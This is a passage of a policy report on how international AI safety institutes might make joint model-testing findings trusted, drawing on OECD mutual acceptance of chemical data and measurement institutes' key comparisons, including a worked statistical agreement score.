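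The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the call. This divided the network, since Australia, Canada, Singapore and the European Commission were among the supporters and four other members were not. Britain stayed out in the same week that Politico reported it had lost access. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The call is not binding, and most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, whose governments are not part of it. The signatories could still require tests of any model sold in their own countries, but only by turning the call into law.

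## What would make developers and governments accept a joint finding

Nobody has to act on a joint finding, even if the two institutes get all the access they need. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* says that members' work on testing "may include" joint exercises and sharing domestic results, but it doesn't commit members to accepting those results. Supporters of joint testing therefore have to show that a joint finding deserves more trust than a national one, or saves more work. Governments already accept each other's test results on chemicals, and national measurement institutes accept each other's calibrations. Both systems took years to build, and AI testing has only some of the features they depend on.

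### Arguments for and against pooling

Developers are most likely to accept a joint finding if it spares them separate tests in each country. Shortly before the network first met, *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that companies might have to prove a product safe by ten metrics in ten jurisdictions. It proposed a common scale on which each government could choose how much robustness to require, as governments do for cars and aircraft. But the scale saves money only if several governments would otherwise require their own tests. Britain and the United States require none, so the saving is small today. It would grow if the countries that called for mandatory testing in September 2026 each wrote their own tests into law.

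Small institutes also have good reason to share work. In 2024 the more established ones had about 20 to 30 staff, and annual budgets were typically around $10 million, though Britain's was about $65 million. Few institutes could cover hacking, biology and AI research on their own. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, argues that joint tests and staff exchanges would build shared knowledge that makes every institute more effective. CSIS agrees but points out that cooperation takes staff time and sometimes money. It advised members to do a few achievable projects well.

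Members can contribute languages too, and native speakers have caught harmful answers that automated graders passed. But the network can't rely on its members for every language. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* points out that it tested agents in Telugu and Hindi although no Indian institute is a member.

The best-funded institutes may dominate joint testing. In all three of the network's exercises, the institutes in the lead also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs, though the records don't show whether this was their choice. CSIS defends leadership by the largest contributors because this rewards investment, and doubts that a rotating leader would achieve much. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* proposes that every participant should lead at least one family of tasks, including the scoring, and should have direct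 access to the models and freedom to publish separately. CSIS's plan would probably produce results faster, but the other plan is better for gaining acceptance, because a government whose staff only translated and graded can vouch for little beyond the results in its own language.

Two teams are unlikely to make the same mistake, a statistical reason for joint testing that writers on the AI institutes have discussed less. Suppose each team has a one-in-ten chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss it only one time in a hundred. *The Critical Role of International Comparisons in Global Metrology System* (Salzenstein, Wu and Pavlyuchenko, 2025) gives an example from measurement science of how a second team helps. In a comparison of electronic noise measurements, reported in 2006, one laboratory's results at 5 MHz were far from everyone else's. The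 laboratory investigated and found a technical fault.

Shared tools weaken this argument. If both teams run the same faulty software, the chance that both miss the ability stays close to one in ten. The network's members save time by using one testing program. They could keep most of that saving, and some of the protection against shared errors, if one institute reran a sample of the tasks with its own software.

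A joint finding might also look less self-interested than one country's, as the former State Department official argued in Just Security about joint assessments of Chinese models. A sceptic can answer that close allies share many interests. CSIS unintentionally supports this objection by urging the United States to lead the network partly to advance American interests abroad, including by influencing the EU's codes of practice for developers, nearly all of whom are American. EU officials could fairly take this as a reason to check American contributions carefully. Members could reduce such suspicion by admitting countries with different interests, but CSIS warns that a larger group might lose its nimbleness and consensus.

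Consensus has drawbacks even in a small group. CSIS acknowledges that it can prevent meaningful collective action, because members may weaken a finding until everyone will sign it, or agree on it too late. The evidence is mixed. Two institutes published a joint text on Kimi K3 a week after its launch, but ten members left danger thresholds out of their common guidance. The institutes could also publish their individual results beside the common statement, as measurement institutes already do, so that cautious wording doesn't hide a worrying result.

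The risk of leaks also grows with the number of institutes, and CSIS notes that the law may limit what institutes can tell each other about a model. They can share their conclusions without sharing the test tasks, but then each has to trust the others' accounts of how they tested.

### What developers have done with joint findings

On 5 December 2024, the day it released o1, OpenAI (2024) published a system card, a document in which a company describes a model and its safety tests. The card mentions the American and British tests in one sentence and adds that they are "not included in this report". The institutes published their results 13 days later, so customers who read the card on the day of release could not yet learn what the two governments had found.

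Anthropic had treated the test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in much the same way. By September 2026, OpenAI was publishing UK AISI's results on GPT-6 Astra in the system card itself. That made a government's results much more prominent, but they came from only one institute, and OpenAI still relied on its own tests to judge whether Astra could automate AI research.

Companies also publish safety frameworks describing which capabilities would lead them to add safeguards or hold a model back. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades these promises. It gives one developer's framework 25% for having outsiders repeat its evaluations. The company offers to work with outside testers on its safeguards if it thinks a release warrants this and good testers are available, but it does not commit to having any evaluation repeated. The framework scores 75% for sharing results because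 the company promises to publish them when it releases a model, though it does not promise to alert anyone if a model reaches its Critical threshold. A company with such a policy may consider a joint finding or ignore it.

No company appears to have said publicly that a joint finding led it to delay a release or change its mind about whether a model had crossed a threshold. Companies have, however, fixed weaknesses that the institutes reported to them.

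The institutes are partly responsible for this record. They published their 2024 reports only after the models were on sale, and they had not set a pass mark, so no model could fail their tests. The Center for AI Policy nonetheless treated the results as failures when it complained that in any other industry, a product that failed key safety tests would be recalled and its successors delayed.

CSIS compares the institutes with the American road safety agency, which crash-tests new cars and rates them out of five stars. Most manufacturers take part willingly because good ratings help to sell cars. AI companies could also advertise good results, but the 2024 reports contained little they could use for this.

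Developers have supported the institutes as organisations. In October 2024, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that signed a letter asking Congress to authorise US AISI, but the letter did not oblige them to accept any particular finding. A company would have a stronger reason to accept outside tests if one set of results got its product into many markets, as has been the case for chemical companies since 1981.

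### Chemicals: one test for many governments

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide usually has to give each government evidence of its effects on people and the environment. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, legally requires its members to accept such evidence from one another if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice. This requirement, set out in the *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981), applies to all 38 members and seven other countries, according to the OECD.

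The test guidelines describe more than 160 methods, including some for measuring how a chemical affects human health or builds up in the environment. Laboratories in different countries can therefore run nearly the same experiment.

Good laboratory practice is a set of rules for how a laboratory organises and records its work. Each study has a named director, who is responsible for it and signs a written plan at the start. Staff record deliberate changes to the plan separately from accidental departures and keep the original data. Quality assurance staff who take no part in the study check that it follows the rules.

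Governments have also had to inspect the laboratories and audit individual studies since 1989, and the duty to accept data covers only countries with an authority that does this, according to the Government of Canada. Countries outside the OECD can join if they adopt the rules on both acceptance and inspection, according to *Being signed up to the OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data agreement* (2019), a blog post by the MHRA, the British medicines regulator.

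If a French laboratory tests a pesticide and the maker wants to sell it in Japan, Japan has to accept the French study as evidence. The OECD describes this principle as "tested once, accepted for assessment everywhere". But Japanese regulators can interpret the results differently and ban a pesticide that France allows. They also decide which kinds of data to require, so they may ask for a study that France does not.

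Governments could accept a joint finding about an AI model without agreeing on how to respond to it. American and European officials disagree about regulation, but they could both accept that a model had solved 45% of a set of hacking tasks. The EU might then impose safeguards while the United States did nothing.

The OECD estimates that governments and industry save about €309 million a year. OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* explains how it reached this figure, which covers its whole programme on chemical safety. Most of the saving comes from new pesticides. Companies introduce about 11 a year, testing each one costs about €21.5 million, and they sell it in an average of 3.5 regions of the world. Without the system, companies might have had to repeat tests for the 2.5 regions beyond the first. Based on surveys of industry, the OECD assumed that each region would have rejected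 35% of the data:

11 × €21.5 million × 2.5 × 35% ≈ €207 million a year

The OECD then added smaller savings on other products and subtracted the programme's running costs of €8.4 million. Nobody can observe how much data governments would have rejected without the system, so the 35% figure is a guess, though the OECD considers it conservative. If the true share were 20%, the saving on pesticides would be about €118 million, still far more than the programme costs.

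By the same calculation, AI companies have less to gain. The savings come from avoiding repeat tests that governments would otherwise require, and few governments yet require any test of an AI model.

In the chemical system, companies commission the tests, laboratories run them and governments inspect the laboratories. In AI, the government institutes run tests themselves, and the network has no arrangement for inspecting the institutes. The network's July 2026 guidance is addressed to independent evaluators, so it would fit the chemical model better. If those evaluators ran the tests and the institutes inspected them, a developer could send the same results to every government. Britain would no longer need an American review to learn what a model could do, although the American government could still press the company not to share the results.

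Keeping the tests current is a harder problem. The OECD has amended its guidelines almost every year, and since 2018 a technical committee has been able to amend them without going back to the Council. At the pace UK AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the cyber tasks models can complete would double more than twice between annual revisions, so a fixed list of tests would soon be too easy. Governments would need to agree on how to write and check new tests, so that they could accept results from tests that did not exist when they signed.

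### How measurement institutes check each other

National measurement institutes keep their countries' standards for units such as the kilogram and the volt, and issue calibration certificates for instruments. In October 1999, institutes from 38 countries and two international organisations agreed to recognise each other's standards and certificates. By January 2021 the arrangement covered institutes from 102 countries and economies, according to *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement*, a summary by the Japanese research institute AIST.

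*Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999), drawn up by the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), is an arrangement between national measurement institutes, not a treaty. It creates no legal obligations, and it commits the institutes but not the regulators in their countries. The institutes' directors signed it with their governments' approval, partly to give later trade agreements a technical basis. The AI network could copy this arrangement more easily than the chemical one because doing so would not require new laws.

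In a key comparison, several institutes measure the same thing to find out how closely they agree. Salzenstein and colleagues describe the usual procedure:

1. A pilot laboratory writes a detailed protocol, and a committee of specialists approves it.
2. The pilot laboratory chooses a travelling standard, an object stable enough to send from one institute to the next, and measures it.
3. Each institute measures the object and reports a value with a full account of its uncertainty. The pilot laboratory keeps remeasuring the object to see whether it has changed.
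4. The pilot laboratory calculates a reference value from the results and works out how far each institute is from it.
5. The participants review a draft report. After they agree on it, the committee reviews and approves it for a public database.

The database lists every institute's result and the reference value. If an institute's result is too far from the reference value and the institute cannot resolve the difference, the database records this. The institute must then withdraw the service concerned or state a larger uncertainty for it. Institutes also need a quality system, and colleagues from other institutes may visit to check their work.

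These comparisons have improved measurement. In a 2013 study of instruments that measure charged particles in the air, some laboratories' results differed from the reference value by more than their stated uncertainty. The study led to a review of how they calculated uncertainty and revealed further possible sources of error. In later comparisons, many institutes measured more accurately and stated more realistic uncertainties.

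A reference value is only the group's best estimate, and the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) accepts that an individual institute may be closer to the truth. Where a reference value makes no sense, the institutes can publish the difference between each pair of results instead. This option would be useful for AI, because a model has no single true score. Its performance changes with the prompts, tools and computing budget.

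### When agreement means little

Measurement institutes often use a simple score to decide whether two results agree. Each institute reports a result *x* with an expanded uncertainty *U*, a margin that should contain the true value about 95% of the time. It is roughly twice the standard error. The score *E* is the gap between the results divided by their combined uncertainty:

*E* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| ÷ √(*U*₁² + *U*₂²)

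A score of up to 1 counts as agreement. Specialists in measuring fluid flow treat scores between 1 and 1.2 as a warning, according to BIPM's *WGFF usage of En-Values* (2025), slides for a workshop of measurement experts. They do not reject such results at once because, when many laboratories take part, one will quite often exceed 1 by chance.

Take an invented example. Two institutes test the same model, each on its own 40 tasks of the same kind. One reports a score of 45% and the other 55%, and *U* is about 16 percentage points for each:

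*E* = 10 ÷ √(16² + 16²) ≈ 0.44

The institutes agree under this rule only because their tests are so imprecise. With 40 tasks each, their scores would have to differ by about 23 points before *E* exceeded 1. With 400 tasks each, *U* would be about 5 points and *E* about 1.4, so the same ten-point gap would count as a disagreement. Two governments that want to announce agreement can therefore make it more likely by using very few tasks.

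*Evaluating Inter-laboratory Comparison Data* (Frahm and Wright, 2022) shows that, in physical measurement, a good score in a comparison does not prove that a laboratory's work is reliable. In one comparison of flow meters, every laboratory passed, but the travelling meter was so sensitive to swirls in the liquid that the results could not show whether the laboratories were accurate. Their accuracy became clear only with a second, more stable meter. Frahm and Wright also took one laboratory's data and doubled the scatter in its repeated measurements. The laboratory's score improved from 1.03 to 0.79, even though its measurements were now less reliable.

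They recommend checking whether a comparison is precise enough to be informative before deciding whether a laboratory has passed. They call the result inconclusive if the uncertainty caused by the travelling standard and by scatter in repeated measurements is more than twice the uncertainty of the laboratory's own equipment.

AI institutes could apply a simpler version by agreeing in advance on the smallest gap that would matter. If that gap were ten points, each institute in the invented example would need about 200 tasks to detect it. Many benchmarks, including Cybench and ExploitBench, have far fewer.

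The formula also assumes that the two results are independent. If both institutes used the same 40 tasks, an unusually hard selection would lower both scores, so it could not explain the gap between them. As with the paired comparison of o1 and Claude, the institutes should then leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The remaining variation between repeated runs might be much smaller, so a ten-point gap could be a clear disagreement.

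On larger tests, the score can pick up real differences. If the margins the network published for its first exercise are standard errors, the British and American results have an *E* of about 1.0 for arithmetic and 9.4 for reading. The reading value is high because the two institutes deliberately used different prompts, not because either made a mistake.

### What AI testing has and what it lacks

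| Condition | Chemicals | Measurement institutes | AI institutes, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common methods | More than 160 test guidelines | A protocol for each comparison | Non-binding guidance on automated tests |
| Checks on the testers | Inspections and study audits | Quality systems, peer review and key comparisons | Three joint exercises, no inspections |
| Promise to accept results | Legally binding on governments | Institutes recognise each other's certificates | None |
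| Freedom to decide policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Benefit to companies | Fewer repeat tests | Certificates that other countries recognise | Small while few governments require tests |

The weights of an open model can be copied exactly, so every AI institute can test an identical copy at the same time. Measurement institutes lack this advantage because a travelling standard can drift or be damaged. In one comparison that Frahm and Wright examined, the travelling meter's calibration drifted by up to 0.23%, far more than the 0.03% uncertainty that two of the laboratories claimed. AI institutes would still have to agree on how to run the model.

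The network's three exercises already resemble key comparisons. Members could get more from them by repeating them regularly, publishing each institute's result with its uncertainty, and requiring an institute with an unexplained deviation to state wider margins in its later reports. Some members have ties to bodies with the relevant expertise. CAISI is part of NIST, which designed the database for key comparisons, and France's national measurement laboratory helped set up the country's AI evaluation programme. UK AISI expects the institutes will need to keep coordinating with standards bodies.

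Regular comparisons could help even when only one institute has access to an unreleased model. If the British and American institutes had repeatedly got matching results on open models, Britain would have some reason to accept an American score for a closed model that its own staff had not seen. But a new model can need different tools and prompts, as the early version of o1 did, so an institute that tested old models well may still test the next one badly. The comparisons also would not give Britain a right to see the American result.

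The AI institutes have not promised to accept each other's results, partly because they have worked together for only about two years. Measurement institutes had compared their standards for more than a century before the 1999 arrangement, which CIPM described as extending confidence that already existed. The AI institutes could start with a narrow promise, such as accepting each other's scores on named automated tests as evidence if the tester followed the common guidance and kept full logs. A member that rejected a result would have to explain why. This would require less agreement than a common danger threshold, and each government could still decide what to do about the model.

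Inspection may be the most useful idea to borrow from the chemical system for assessing whether a model can automate AI research. Some of the evidence would be in a developer's project records and computing logs, which it would not want to send to several governments. In the chemical system, inspectors visit the laboratory and audit the study, and other countries then accept the data. Inspectors from one country, or a small team from several, could examine an AI developer's records on its premises and certify how it had measured the speed of its research. Other governments would receive the resulting figures but not the confidential records. They would have to trust the inspectors, and the developer's home government would have to let the inspectors in.
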